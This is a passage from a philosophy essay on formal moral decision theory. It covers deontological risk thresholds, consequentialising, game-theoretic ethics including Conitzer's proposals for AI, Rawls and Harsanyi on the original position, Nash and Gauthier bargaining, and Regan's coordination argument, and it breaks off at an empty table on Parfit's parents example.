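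Tarsney reaches a similar result by arguing instead that deontologists should evaluate each choice separately, because they do not allow someone to tell one lie now even to prevent himself from telling five later. Shooting both skiers is then two choices, and no threshold applies to the pair. Jackson and Smith had anticipated something like this by supposing that the marksman is skilled enough to hit both skiers with one bullet. Tarsney answers that these are still two choices if the marksman could also have shot either skier alone. But if his only options are to shoot both or neither, it is a single choice and exceeds the threshold. The marksman may therefore kill both skiers with one bullet only if he could also have killed them separately, which Tarsney admits is extremely counterintuitive.

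Tarsney also tries to explain where a threshold could come from. Someone has a ticket for a big game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house this afternoon. If he made no promise, going to the game is worth 20 and painting is worth 5. If he did promise, painting fulfils an absolute duty and ranks above every other outcome, while going to the game violates that duty and ranks below every other outcome. Let *p* be the probability that he promised. Painting has probability *p* of a result at least as good as 20, and going to the game has probability 1 − *p*. Painting is also at least as likely as the game to reach every other level of value. So once *p* is at least 0.5, going to the game has no advantage at any level, and choosing it would be irrational. This threshold is not arbitrary, but it is lax. By this test alone, a judge could disregard a 49 per cent chance that she was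 punishing an innocent person. Tarsney replies that the threshold is a minimum, and that deontologists may find other grounds for a stricter one.

Seth Lazar's reply in *Duty and Doubt* is more ambitious, because he wants a decision theory for deontologists in general. He thinks they have avoided the subject partly because standard decision theory looks so much like consequentialism, and its usual justifications do not help. One is that maximising expected utility brings the best results in the long run, which won't persuade someone who denies that good results justify every means. Another derives the rule from axioms of consistent preference, but Lazar objects that a moral monster could satisfy those axioms.

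He keeps two ideas from the orthodox theory. The first is that the reasons for and against an act are at least roughly comparable along some dimension. They need not simply add up, so he can accept Dancy's point that they may cancel or amplify each other. The second is that a reason counts in proportion to the probability that it applies. But he rejects the rule that one must always choose the act with the highest total. Suppose you have the last ticket to a play and a friend would enjoy it slightly more than you would. Giving her the ticket would have the better outcome, but most deontologists think you may keep it, which a maximising rule does not allow.

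Proportional weighting removes the jump in the skier case. Let saving ten people be worth 10 and killing an innocent person be worth −100. Each shot is then worth 10 − 0.04 × 100 = 6, and the two together are worth 12, so if either shot is permissible on this weighting, both are. But the prohibition is no longer absolute, since a benefit of more than 100 would outweigh killing someone known to be innocent. Lazar can soften this by making the wrong greater when the victim is more likely to be innocent, because taking a larger risk with someone's life is more disrespectful to them. Tarsney still thinks that weighing expectations gives up most of what was distinctive about deontology.

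Others have tried to keep the prohibitions absolute. Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019), in *Axiological absolutism and risk*, argue that absolutism can answer its critics with orthodox expected utility theory. Martin Smith shows why this is difficult. If no number of headaches can outweigh a death, and every headache adds the same amount of harm, a death must be infinitely bad. Counting each further headache half as much as the one before would avoid the infinity, since any number of them would total less than twice the first. But the hundredth sufferer could reasonably object that his headache counts for almost nothing. Smith prefers to score outcomes on several dimensions, with lives and headaches on separate ones, and to ignore sufficiently small risks.

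Ignoring small risks brings back a difficulty that Lazar raises about all thresholds. A fire chief who may ignore any possibility with a probability below 1 per cent could divide "the wind changes" into a hundred kinds of change and ignore them all. To solve this, Smith judges whether a risk is negligible by how abnormal the outcome would be rather than how improbable it is.

All these authors consider a single shooter. If two officers each cover one skier, each may shoot under the 95 per cent rule, yet the chance that at least one innocent person dies is 7.84 per cent. Perhaps the commander who gave both orders has exceeded the limit, but a threshold defined for "the agent" does not settle whether two officers acting on their own judgement should count as one agent.

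### Turning every theory into a ranking

A more general approach is to give all moral theories the same formal structure. James Dreier and Douglas Portmore have argued that any plausible theory can be restated as an instruction to bring about the highest-ranked outcome. The method, called consequentialising, starts with the theory's verdicts about which acts are permitted. One includes whatever the theory counts for or against an act in the description of its outcome, then ranks the outcomes so that the permitted acts have the highest-ranked ones.

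Suppose a doctor may not break her promise to a patient even to stop two colleagues from breaking theirs. A consequentialiser has her rank the outcome in which she breaks a promise below the outcome in which they do. Each colleague must likewise put his own breach lowest, so the ranking is relative to the agent. If the three doctors sit on a committee together, they have three rankings of the same events, and consequentialising gives them no way to choose between the rankings. Portmore also allows for permissions to favour oneself. On his view an act is wrong only if some alternative ranks higher both morally and when the agent's own interests count as well.

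Campbell Brown argued in "Consequentialize This" (2011) that there are limits to the method. If every theory were consequentialist, he pointed out, calling a theory consequentialist would say nothing about it. He starts from the idea of maximising the good and derives three conditions that any consequentialist theory must meet:

- All agents share the same ranking of outcomes. The promising doctor's theory fails this.
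- At least one of the available acts is always right. A theory that recognises genuine dilemmas, in which a person does wrong whatever she does, fails this.
- Roughly, the verdicts in different situations all fit a single ranking.

An example from Frances Kamm, which Lazar uses in *Duty and Doubt*, shows how a theory could fail the last condition. A person may play golf instead of saving a drowning child at great risk to himself. He may also save the child instead of keeping an appointment. But he may not play golf instead of keeping the appointment. If "may choose" meant "ranks at least as high", golf would rank at least as high as the rescue, and the rescue at least as high as the appointment. Golf would then rank at least as high as the appointment, which contradicts the third judgement. Lazar thinks consequentialisers are probably right that every theory yields some ranking, but wrong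 that a maximising rule can represent every plausible theory once there is risk.

Franz Dietrich and Christian List proposed a different representation in "What Matters and How It Matters" (2017). They describe a theory by which properties of the options it treats as relevant and how it weighs combinations of those properties. An option is permissible if its relevant properties are at least as good as those of any other option. The relevant properties may depend on what else is available, which helps explain Amartya Sen's example of a polite guest who takes an apple if there are two in the bowl but leaves the last one. No ranking of "apple" and "no apple" fits both choices, but both make sense once "takes the last apple" is a relevant property. Two theories can also agree on every verdict but differ in what they treat as relevant, and recording only their rankings would miss this difference.

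This is probably the best answer to the complaint that principle-based theories cannot be formal, because it does not require converting them into another kind of theory first. It also accommodates particularism, since the weighing can be as irregular as a particularist likes. But such a representation records a theory's verdicts without supplying any, and it starts from one agent's options in one situation. To apply it to the two wards, a user would still have to decide whether "matches the other doctor's choice" is a property of an act, and what a doctor should do when she cannot yet know whether her act has it.

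### The trust game and the runaway train

Conitzer and colleagues approached the problem from computer science, where a better algorithm for a general type of decision problem can improve many AI applications at once. Moral decisions had no comparable general theory, and the researchers worried that designers would have to rely on new ad hoc rules for each application. They proposed starting from game theory and adding what it leaves out.

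Conitzer and colleagues begin with the trust game, which they draw as a tree with one branch for each possible move. If the first player hands back $50 of her $100, the second receives $150. He might return $75, leaving her with $125. Because the game is so simple, they doubt that people share money in it mainly through bad reasoning. They think a second player who kept everything would be betraying the first. She knowingly put him in a position to benefit them both, and he would be using it to benefit himself at her expense.

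Utilities fixed before the game cannot reflect a betrayal, so solving the game and working out what the players owe each other have to be done together. Conitzer had already tried this with Joshua Letchford and Kamal Jain in 2008. Their method solves the game, changes the players' preferences based on the solution, and then solves it again. The second player now wants the first to receive at least what she could have had in the previous solution, unless that would leave him with less than he would have had. If she hands over all $100 and he receives $300, he will want to return at least $100. Trusting him can no longer leave her worse off, though at this first step he could still keep $200. The method covers only two-player games in which the players can see every earlier move, so it would not apply to the two doctors if they prescribe at the same time.

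In the second example, a runaway train will kill one innocent person unless somebody diverts it onto another track, where it will kill a different innocent person. Many people think that diverting it would be wrong, because it means doing harm, while leaving it alone only allows harm. The game tree has two branches, each ending in one death, and swapping the victims' names turns one branch into the other. The labels "divert" and "leave alone" are not formally part of the game, so any method that works from the tree alone must treat the two acts alike. Conitzer and colleagues suggest marking one act at every decision point as the "passive" one.

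The label lets a formal method use the distinction, but someone still has to apply it. Suppose a patient's ventilator stops unless a nurse presses a button every hour. Not pressing it involves no movement, yet most people would say that a nurse who deliberately let it stop had killed the patient. Whoever applies the label must first decide whether not pressing the button counts as passive, and philosophers have argued about such cases for decades. The train case names three people, but two of them have no moves, so in the terms used for the hospital it is the problem of an isolated agent rather than a game.

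Conitzer and colleagues expected that other additions would be necessary, for example to represent what people deserve because of things they did before the game began. They also proposed a second approach, in which people judge many dilemmas and a program learns from the judgements which features make acts right or wrong. The result of a moral analysis of the game could be one of those features. They wanted abstract descriptions partly because AI systems in 2017 could not cope with dilemmas in ordinary language, a reason that is much weaker now. Their observation that people judge the same dilemma differently when the wording changes is still relevant. A program meant to predict human judgements has to reproduce this effect, while one meant to judge coherently may have to avoid it.

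### Braithwaite's prediction

Formal work on moral problems with several decision-makers had started more than sixty years earlier. In 1954 Richard Braithwaite gave his inaugural lecture at Cambridge, *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*. According to the 2021 entry on game theory and ethics in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he was the first professional philosopher to apply game theory formally to a problem in ethics.

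Braithwaite's problem was how to divide something fairly between people with different interests. Luke plays the piano and Matthew plays the jazz trumpet. They live within earshot of each other and have only the same hour free each evening. Each would like to play alone. Luke's worst outcome is both of them playing at once, while Matthew would rather they both played than neither did. Braithwaite adapted Nash's theory of bargaining and concluded that out of every 43 evenings Luke should play on 17 and Matthew on 26. Matthew gets more because he has less to lose if they fail to agree. John Rawls objected that a principle which rewards people for being better placed to threaten others is not a principle of fairness. Because the lecture stated a moral problem with two choosers completely and formally, critics could say exactly which step they rejected.

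Braithwaite predicted that game theory would transform moral philosophy. In 2004 the first version of the entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy said this had not happened, and a later revision repeated the assessment, though both noted a steadily growing number of important publications. The entry that replaced them in 2021 is more favourable, but the difference is more in emphasis than in substance. It accepts that game theory has not transformed moral philosophy as it did some of the social sciences, but says it "has made significant inroads into moral and political philosophy". It lists work on conventions, social norms and the social contract, and names David Gauthier and Ken Binmore as arguably the first to build whole moral theories on game theory.

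Much of this work explains morality without saying what anyone ought to do. In *The Emergence of Norms* (1977), Edna Ullmann-Margalit argues that moral norms help people avoid outcomes in which everyone does worse than they could have because each pursued their own interest. As noted in the older entry, a person can know what a norm is for without knowing whether she must obey it. Theories of how norms evolve have a similar limitation, because an unjust norm can be as stable as a good one.

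The same entry questions whether game theory describes moral agents fully enough. One merchant might never cheat because he is honest, and another because cheating would not pay. In models of repeated games, a reputation is only a record of past moves, so the two merchants have the same reputation, even though most people would praise only the honest one.

But the entry also discusses Hawk-Dove, a game in which two parties want the same thing and the stable results are those in which one fights for it and the other gives way. A population may therefore settle into a mixture of characters. If so, a moral theorist may have no good reason to recommend the same disposition to everyone, which a theory addressed to one person at a time could easily miss. Advice about what "the agent" should be like would have to take account of who the others are.

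### How far "seldom" is accurate

The classic statements of the major ethical theories seldom set out decision problems formally. This is less true of modern consequentialists, since those who judge acts by expected value can usually fill in a decision table once they have the facts. It was true of deontologists until quite recently. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, lists eight works that address risk by ignoring small enough chances of breaching a duty, seven of them published in or after 2008. *Anton's Game* (2017) extends the discussion to repeated decisions, where tiny risks and sunk costs begin to matter. Even so, Lazar complained in *Duty and Doubt* that deontologists had no systematic account of how to decide under uncertainty.

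This newer work has done much less to model a second chooser. The marksman, the painter's friend, the doctor with three medicines and the person at the railway switch all decide alone. Philosophers who model several choosers have mostly studied contracts, conventions and the evolution of norms, and the older encyclopedia entry sorts most of them into contractarians and evolutionary theorists. The newer work and these models of several choosers could help each other. A deontologist who wanted to know what two officers with one skier each may do would need the newer work's account of risk and the other models' account of what each officer can expect from the other.

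## Theories that let one reasoner stand in for everyone

One person can work through several well-known moral theories alone, even though the theories seem to involve many people. These theories appeal to an observer who sympathises with everyone, to the laws of a community of equals, or to an agreement that nobody could reasonably refuse. In each case, other people take part only as the reasoner imagines them.

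### The spectator and the lawgiver

In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Adam Smith held that people judge their own conduct by imagining how an impartial spectator would see it. The spectator is well informed and sympathetic but has no stake in the matter. A man who quarrels with his brother over an inheritance feels his own grievance vividly and his brother's hardly at all. If he imagines how a stranger who understood both of them would see the quarrel, he will probably moderate his demands, even without hearing from his brother.

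Smith's spectator mainly judges whether someone's feelings and acts are fitting. In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, Rawls (1999) describes a spectator who does more, and whom he associates with utilitarianism. This spectator experiences everyone's desires as if they were his own and organises them into a single system, giving each its appropriate weight. An ideal legislator then adjusts society's rules to satisfy as much of that system as possible. Rawls compares the legislator to a consumer deciding what to buy, since each has one set of desires and limited means.

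Under Immanuel Kant's test, which Habermas wanted to replace with a discussion, the reasoner must be able to act on her principle and, at the same time, will that everyone else act on it too. In Kant's example, a man borrows money and promises to repay it, knowing that he can't. If everyone in need made such promises, nobody would believe them, and his own promise would not get him the money. He can work this out without knowing what any other borrower does.

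Kant also imagined a "kingdom of ends", a community whose members all make the laws they obey and never treat one another merely as means. The members set aside their personal differences and private aims when they legislate, so they should all arrive at the same laws, and any one of them could legislate for the rest. One difficulty is that the result of Kant's test depends on how the reasoner describes her principle. If the borrower's principle is to make false promises only on a Tuesday in a town he is about to leave, universal adoption might do little damage to trust. Most people would call that description rigged, but nobody else takes part in the exercise to object.

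In *Ethical theory and utilitarianism*, Hare combined a Kantian test with utilitarian weighing. He considered a man who uses electricity during a power crisis, against government instructions, because enough other people are saving it. The man gains and apparently nobody loses. Hare asked whether he would permit others to do this while he went without, and answered that he would not. He also argued that cheating harms even people who never discover it, because they strongly want not to be cheated. Unlike theorists who use universalisation to solve games, Hare posed a question with a single chooser, who imagines himself in the place of each person affected.

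### One chooser behind the veil

Rawls replaced the spectator with an agreement made in what he calls the original position, where the parties choose principles of justice for the main institutions of their society. A veil of ignorance hides their class, talents and idea of a good life from them, though they know general facts about economics and psychology. Each tries to secure as much as she can of the primary goods, such as liberties, opportunities and income, which are useful for almost any plan of life. The parties are not concerned with one another's interests, but because none knows who she will turn out to be, each has to consider everybody's position.

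Rawls argues that the parties in the original position would choose equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity, and would allow economic inequalities only if these benefit the worst-off. He calls this last requirement the difference principle.

The parties are equally rational and the veil hides their differences, so the same arguments convince them all and they do not negotiate. Rawls concludes that one can view the agreement "from the standpoint of one person selected at random". He imagines a referee who passes proposals between the parties and forbids coalitions, then observes that the referee is superfluous. Nobody can hold out for better terms, because nobody knows which terms would be better for her. Without the veil, he says, the bargaining would be hopelessly complicated. The one exception is saving for later generations. The parties know that they are contemporaries,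 so they could all benefit by agreeing to save nothing, and Rawls has to add a further assumption to prevent this.

The original position is therefore a decision problem with one effective chooser, who is uncertain which place in society she will have. Rawls has her follow the maximin rule, which selects the option whose worst outcome is best. The economist John Harsanyi thought this a serious mistake. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), he imagines a doctor with enough antibiotic for only one of two patients critically ill with pneumonia. One patient is otherwise healthy, while the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. According to Harsanyi, the difference principle implies that the cancer patient should get the drug, because he is worse off, whereas the common-sense choice is the patient who would benefit far more.

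Rawls answered in 1974 that he did not intend maximin for small-scale situations such as a doctor's treatment of her patients. Harsanyi replied that a country faces the same choice when it allocates medical staff among hundreds of thousands of patients, and he asked how many people it takes before different moral principles apply. This is a good reply if maximin is supposed to be a general principle of morality, but it is less damaging to a principle for the basic institutions of a society, especially one that identifies the worst-off by their share of primary goods.

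T. M. Scanlon did without the veil of ignorance in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He proposed that an act is wrong if it would be ruled out by any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced general agreement. To apply the test, one compares the burden that a principle places on a person in one position with the burdens that the alternatives place on people in others. In Scanlon's example, Jones is trapped under equipment in a television transmitter room and is getting painful electric shocks. Rescuing him now would interrupt a World Cup match for a very large audience. Scanlon compares Jones's complaint with each viewer's separately. No viewer's complaint is nearly as serious, so Jones should be rescued at once, however many people are watching.

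Scanlon's test keeps people more separate than the utilitarian spectator does, but it still does not require them to meet. The test is what they could reasonably reject, so a real person's stubborn refusal would not make a principle invalid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore groups Scanlon with Harsanyi and Rawls, as theorists of an unbiased choice that a single agent could in principle make.

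### Harsanyi's two arguments

In 1953, Harsanyi imagined a choice made without knowing one's own position. Rawls first used the idea in print four years later. Harsanyi's two arguments for utilitarianism rest on different assumptions.

One such theory is based on equal chances. Suppose someone must choose between two social systems, and in either system would have the same probability, 1/*n*, of being each of its *n* members. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, specifies that the chooser would take on the members' tastes as well as their circumstances. The chooser's expected utility is then (*u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*ₙ)/*n*, which is the average utility of the members, so a chooser who maximises expected utility will choose the system with the higher average.

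Rawls objected that the chooser has no evidence for these probabilities. Harsanyi answered that a person who follows maximin acts as if he were almost certain to be the worst-off member of society, which is much harder to justify. He added that one can also read the equal chances as the moral principle that everyone's interests deserve the same initial weight. That reading avoids the dispute about evidence, but the argument then assumes equal weights rather than deriving them.

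His other argument is the aggregation theorem of 1955, which needs neither a veil nor equal chances. It has three conditions:

1. Each person's preferences among uncertain prospects satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, so that numbers can represent them.
2. The moral ranking of those prospects satisfies the same axioms.
3. If everyone is indifferent between two prospects, the moral ranking is indifferent between them too.

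These conditions imply that the moral value of a prospect is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, *a*₁*u*₁ + *a*₂*u*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*u*ₙ, plus a constant that does not affect the ranking. Harsanyi noted that the conditions allow negative weights. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* rules these out with a stronger third condition, which adds that one prospect is better than another if it is at least as good for everyone and better for someone.

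An example shows roughly why the formula has to be a sum. Ruth and Omar are doctors who must agree on how to share night shifts. Policy A gives Ruth a utility of 8 and Omar 3, and policy B gives them 5 each. If they toss a coin between the policies, their expected utilities are 6.5 and 4. The moral value of the toss can depend only on those two numbers, by the third condition, and must lie halfway between the values of A and B, by the second. Weighted sums are the formulas that do this for every possible mixture.

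However, the theorem does not determine the choice between A and B, because it does not fix the weights. With equal weights, A wins by 11 to 10, but if Omar's utility counts double, B wins by 15 to 14.

Peter Diamond challenged the second condition in 1967. Suppose two patients have equal claims to one dose of a drug, and giving it to either would be equally good. Expected utility theory then implies that tossing a coin is no better than giving the dose to the first patient, though many people think the toss is fairer because it gives both a chance. A defender of the theorem could include the fairness of the procedure in the description of the outcome. But the patients' utilities would then have to reflect that fairness, or the third condition would prevent it from making the toss better.

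Amartya Sen and others questioned whether the theorem supports utilitarianism at all. It shows that one can represent the moral ranking by adding certain numbers, but not that those numbers measure well-being. Rawls similarly worried that the numbers reflect people's attitudes to risk, because they come from choices among gambles. Harsanyi replied with the case of a man who pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning $1,000. In his view, the man gambles because $1,000 matters at least a thousand times as much to him as $5. But the purchase is also compatible with the man simply enjoying gambling. Mongin (1994) proved a version of the theorem that covers many possible sets of individual utilities instead of one fixed set. He argued that this answers at least one of Sen's major objections, but accepted that several questions of interpretation remain.

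### The distinction between persons

Rawls's most famous objection to utilitarianism concerns how its supporters arrive at it. A person may sensibly accept a loss now for a greater gain later. *The Separateness of Persons Objection* gives the example of going to the dentist. Rawls thought that utilitarians extend this principle to society, so that one person's loss is acceptable whenever it brings others a greater gain. But the dental patient who bears the pain also gets the benefit, whereas a society that makes the same kind of trade imposes losses on some people to benefit others. Rawls concluded that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons."

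In Rawls's Kantian version of this charge, favouring one patient because he would benefit more treats the other merely as a means. Harsanyi answered that treating someone as a means involves using his body, his abilities or perhaps his property without proper concern for his interests. A patient who does not get the antibiotic had no prior right to it, and nobody has used him for anything. If denying him the drug did treat him as a means, then giving it to him for a minor need when another patient vitally needed it would treat that other patient as a means even more. R. M. Hare made a simpler reply, which *sacrifice and separate persons* (2005) quotes, that equal concern for people means giving equal weight to their interests, as utilitarianism requires.

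Harsanyi's reply is persuasive about the antibiotic, but less so when the greater good requires taking something a person already has a right to, such as his liberty. Hare's reply shows that everyone counts, which Rawls can accept. Rawls objects that, after counting everyone, the utilitarian lets one person's gain cancel another's loss.

Rawls's original position reduces to a single chooser, as Harsanyi's does, so the two sides disagree about what that chooser may do, not about how many choosers there are. Harsanyi lets her accept a small chance of a terrible life if the odds are good enough, while Rawls does not let her treat gains in better positions as making up for the worst one. Harsanyi's chooser takes the gamble on her own behalf, but the people who would end up with the terrible lives never agreed to it.

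### Bargainers who know who they are

In bargaining theories, the parties know their own interests and will accept only terms that are good for them. John Nash described a bargaining problem by the utilities that the parties could reach together and the nonagreement point, which is what each gets if they fail to agree. His solution is the outcome with the largest product of the parties' gains over that point. Nash proved in 1950 that it is the only solution to meet four conditions:

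- No other outcome is better for one party without being worse for another.
- If the parties' situations are identical, they get the same.
- Changing the scale or the zero point of a party's utilities makes no difference.
- Removing options that the parties would not have chosen makes no difference.

Suppose Ruth and Omar's ward closes if they can't agree, and both value that outcome at 0. The table compares Nash's product with the sum of their utilities and with the lower of their two utilities, which maximin maximizes. The last two columns double Omar's scale.

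| Measure | Policy A | Policy B | A, Omar's scale doubled | B, Omar's scale doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilities (Ruth, Omar) | (8, 3) | (5, 5) | (8, 6) | (5, 10) |
| Sum | **11** | 10 | 14 | **15** |
| Lower utility | 3 | **5** | **6** | 5 |
| Product of gains | 24 | **25** | 48 | **50** |

Doubling Omar's scale changes nothing about him, since only the relative sizes of the gaps between his utilities matter. Yet the sum now favours B instead of A, and maximin favours A instead of B. Using either rule therefore requires information that Ruth's and Omar's separate preferences do not contain.

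Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, explains that the two rules need different information. Adding utilities requires comparing differences, here Ruth's loss of 3 and Omar's gain of 2 if they move from A to B. Applying maximin requires comparing levels, to know which of them is worse off. If we add 3 to each of Omar's original utilities, the sums still favour A, by 14 to 13, but the lower utilities become 6 for A and 5 for B, so maximin switches to A.

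Nash's ranking stays the same under both changes. Doubling Omar's scale doubles both products, and adding 3 to all his utilities, including the one for nonagreement, leaves his gains unchanged. This is a clear advantage if nobody can meaningfully compare Ruth's utilities with Omar's. If people can compare them, it is also a limitation, because Nash's method ignores how much more the choice may matter to one person than to the other. The choice between A and B might decide whether Omar ever sees his children awake but affect only Ruth's convenience.

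Harsanyi thought comparing different people's utilities was difficult but unavoidable. Someone with a spare concert ticket considers which friend would enjoy it most. A person judging whether a fish-heavy diet is fair to the students in a dormitory has to consider how much they like fish, regardless of her own tastes. He believed that the same psychological laws shape everyone's preferences, so anyone with another person's biology and life history would have that person's utilities. But he admitted that he might never be able to tell whether admirers of very esoteric abstract art really enjoyed it or were deceiving themselves.

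In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier argued that moral constraints are justified if rational people who care about their own interests would accept them in a bargain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Game Theory and Ethics*, his solution measures each party's gain as a fraction of the most she could have gained, then makes the smallest fraction as large as possible. If policy A gives Ruth all of her possible gain and Omar 0.6 of his, while policy B gives Ruth 0.625 of hers and Omar all of his, Gauthier's rule selects B. Because the rule uses only fractions, rescaling either party's gains doesn't change the result.

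Critics object, as Rawls did to Braithwaite, that theories like this reward bargaining power. Suppose Ruth gets an offer from another hospital, and her nonagreement utility rises to 2. The products are now 6 × 3 = 18 for A and 3 × 5 = 15 for B. Under Gauthier's rule, the smallest fraction is still 0.6 for A but falls to 0.5 for B. Both solutions switch to A, which is worse for Omar, though neither policy has changed and he needs his sleep as much as before. The effect can be large. In Braithwaite's case of the pianist and the trumpeter, Nash's solution would give Luke, the pianist, only one evening in 14, compared with Braithwaite's 17 in 43.

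Gauthier tried to limit this by excluding advantages that people gain by making others worse off. If Ruth had improved her position by sabotaging Omar's career, that gain would not count, but an honest job offer or inherited talent still would. People who have nothing to offer the others, such as those with very severe disabilities, may have no place in the bargain. Gauthier can reply that a morality based on mutual advantage extends no further, but most people think they have duties to such people, and they will need another theory to explain those duties.

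Bargaining theories keep the parties' interests distinct, but one person who knows the utilities and the nonagreement point can usually calculate the solution. Other theorists model the bargaining itself as a series of offers and counter-offers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most influential of these models give a definite result only for two parties dividing something they can split as finely as they like.

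### What an imagined agreement can establish

An imagined agreement does not bind anyone in the way that a promise does. Ronald Dworkin pointed out that a hypothetical contract is not a contract at all. Rawls thought its force came from conditions that people already accept, such as that nobody should design principles of justice to suit his own wealth or talents. The original position combines several such conditions so that one can see what follows from them. A rich man who thinks that taxes for welfare are unjust can ask whether he would think so if he did not know that he was rich. If he accepts the conditions and the reasoning, he has grounds to accept the conclusion, even without an actual agreement.

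The single reasoner's conclusion depends on the conditions he starts with. Rawls and Harsanyi both put a self-interested chooser behind a veil, but Rawls derived the difference principle and Harsanyi derived average utility. Rawls was open about adjusting the conditions: "We want to define the original position so that we get the desired solution." He meant that one should revise the conditions and one's moral judgements together until they fit. Two careful people could do this and end up with different principles. Even people with the same principles may disagree about policy. Harsanyi admitted that equally intelligent and well-informed utilitarians will sometimes disagree, because they have to estimate other people's utilities and the effects of each policy. If the members of a hospital committee have all done the exercise and reached different answers, they still need some way to decide,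 such as a vote.

Another difficulty is that the spectator knows everyone's desires perfectly, but a medical director choosing between A and B has to ask Ruth and Omar. If she adds up the utilities they report, Omar can get B, which he prefers, by doubling his. If she uses maximin, Ruth can get A by halving hers, since the lower utilities would then be 3 for A and 2.5 for B. Rescaling utilities achieves nothing under Nash's solution, but Ruth could still mislead the director by inventing a job offer. Harsanyi saw the value of letting people speak for themselves. He wrote that steelworkers who press for their own interests know what they are talking about, whereas benevolent millionaires far away may be quite wrong about what steelworkers want.

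An imagined agreement also leaves open what to do about people who break it. Rawls's parties reject principles they expect to find too hard to live by, but otherwise they assume that everyone will comply. Gauthier argued that it is rational to become the kind of person who cooperates with others of the same kind. Some critics doubt that people can reliably recognise such cooperators.

In the two-ward outbreak, for example, any sensible imagined agreement would have both doctors use the experimental drug. But if one prescribes the conventional drug anyway, the other will do more harm by keeping to the agreement than by abandoning it too.

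## When each person does right and the group does not

When both doctors in the two-ward outbreak prescribe the conventional drug, each does the most good possible given the other's choice, but together they miss a much better result. Allan Gibbard described a case with this structure in a 1965 article on rule utilitarianism. Donald Regan credits Gibbard in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980) and builds the book around an almost identical example.

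### Two buttons

Regan imagines a world with only two moral agents, Whiff and Poof. Each can press a button or leave it alone, and neither can influence the other. Regan assigns each combination of choices a number for the value of the resulting world as a whole, so the two have no conflicting aims.

| | Poof presses | Poof does not press |
|---|---|---|
| Whiff presses | 10 | 0 |
| Whiff does not press | 0 | 6 |

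Under act utilitarianism, what Whiff ought to do depends on what Poof does. If Poof presses, Whiff ought to press, because 10 is more than 0. If Poof does not press, Whiff ought not to either, because 6 is more than 0. The same goes for Poof, so both act rightly if both press, but both also act rightly if neither does. Each of these combinations of choices is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody could do better by changing only her own choice.

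Regan says that act utilitarianism is indeterminate here, because everyone can comply with it perfectly and the results can still differ in value. But the theory never rules out the best result. When a group has done the best it can, no member could have improved matters by acting differently alone, or the group could have done better. Universal compliance is therefore necessary for the best result but not sufficient.

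How much this matters depends on what one wants from the theory. According to *Doing Our "Best"?* (Hayward, 2023), the early utilitarians cared more about social and political reform than about personal decisions. A later tradition, running from Sidgwick to Derek Parfit and Peter Singer, made utilitarianism mainly a theory of how individuals should act. A reformer would call the outcome of 6 a failure, even though a theorist who assesses Whiff and Poof one at a time finds neither of them to blame for it.

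J. L. Mackie, defending act utilitarianism, argued that rational people of goodwill who know the numbers, and know this about each other, will both press. They probably would, but Regan replies that Mackie is relying on common sense rather than the act-utilitarian principle. If both leave their buttons alone, that principle condemns neither of them.

Two people in identical positions can sometimes do better by acting differently than by picking the better of the two ways of acting alike. Regan illustrates this by changing the values so that both pressing yields 3, one pressing alone yields 4, and neither pressing yields 0. Whiff and Poof are still in identical positions, but if they act alike they can get no more than 3.

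### Why no theory about acts alone can succeed

Regan thought consequentialists want two things from a theory. Anyone who follows it should produce the best results available in her circumstances, and if everyone follows it, they should produce the best results available to them as a group. Act utilitarianism guarantees only the first. A theory that required everyone to do her part in the best overall plan, whatever others did, would guarantee only the second, because Whiff would have to press even when Poof will not, which produces 0.

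He strengthened these demands and combined them into a condition he called adaptability. A theory is adaptable if, in any situation, the agents who satisfy it together produce the best consequences they can, given the behaviour of those who do not. This must hold whether one person in a hundred satisfies the theory, or sixty, or all of them.

Regan then proved that a theory cannot be adaptable if it assesses only each agent's own act. For any given behaviour by the others, such a theory identifies at least one permitted act, and an agent satisfies it simply by doing a permitted act, whatever her reasons. Suppose that some theory of this kind were adaptable. The argument runs as follows:

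1. Anyone who satisfies the theory must do the best she can given what the other person does. Otherwise the people satisfying it could have achieved more if she alone had acted differently.
2. Suppose Poof does not press. Whiff then does best by not pressing, so the theory cannot permit him to press.
3. The theory must permit Whiff to do something, so it permits him not to press. Because it assesses nothing except his act, he satisfies it completely by not pressing.
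4. By the same reasoning, if Whiff does not press, Poof satisfies the theory by not pressing.
5. So if neither presses, both satisfy the theory.
6. But an adaptable theory guarantees the best joint result when everyone satisfies it. The best is 10 and they have produced 6, so the theory is not adaptable after all.

In the proof, the permitted act can depend on what the other person does, and the result applies to both act and rule utilitarianism. A better way of identifying right acts would not help either. If Whiff and Poof each had an infallible method for finding the best act given the other's choice, both could apply it correctly and still not push their buttons.

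The proof does not apply to a theory that demands something besides an act. Regan gives a deliberately silly example in which each of two people must press her button if the other presses his. If the other does not press, she must not press either, and must also move her finger further from her button than he moves his. They cannot both do that, so they can both satisfy the theory only by pressing. A serious theory would also have to add some requirement that people cannot jointly meet while settling for the worse result. Regan's own theory adds requirements about agents' attitudes and their beliefs about who is willing to cooperate.

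An individualist can instead give up the demand that a group must do as well as it can when all its members do what they ought. This demand is close to what Fred Feldman called the principle of moral harmony. Hedden (2020), in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, a paper on how far consequentialism requires people to do their part in joint efforts, notes that Feldman gave independent reasons to doubt the principle. Rejecting the demand is consistent but awkward for a consequentialist, who thinks that good results make acts right. Deontologists can reject it more comfortably, because they never claimed that right acts must add up to the best outcome. But Parfit argued that ordinary morality has its own problem, which is worse in one respect.

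### Parents who put their own children first

Most people believe they owe more to their own children than to other people's. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, considers parents who can each either help their own child or give a greater benefit to someone else's. Suppose each of two parents can give her own child a benefit worth 2 or the other parent's child a benefit worth 3. In the table, the first number in each cell is the total benefit to the first parent's child.

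| | Second parent helps her own child | Second parent helps the other's child |
|---|---|---|
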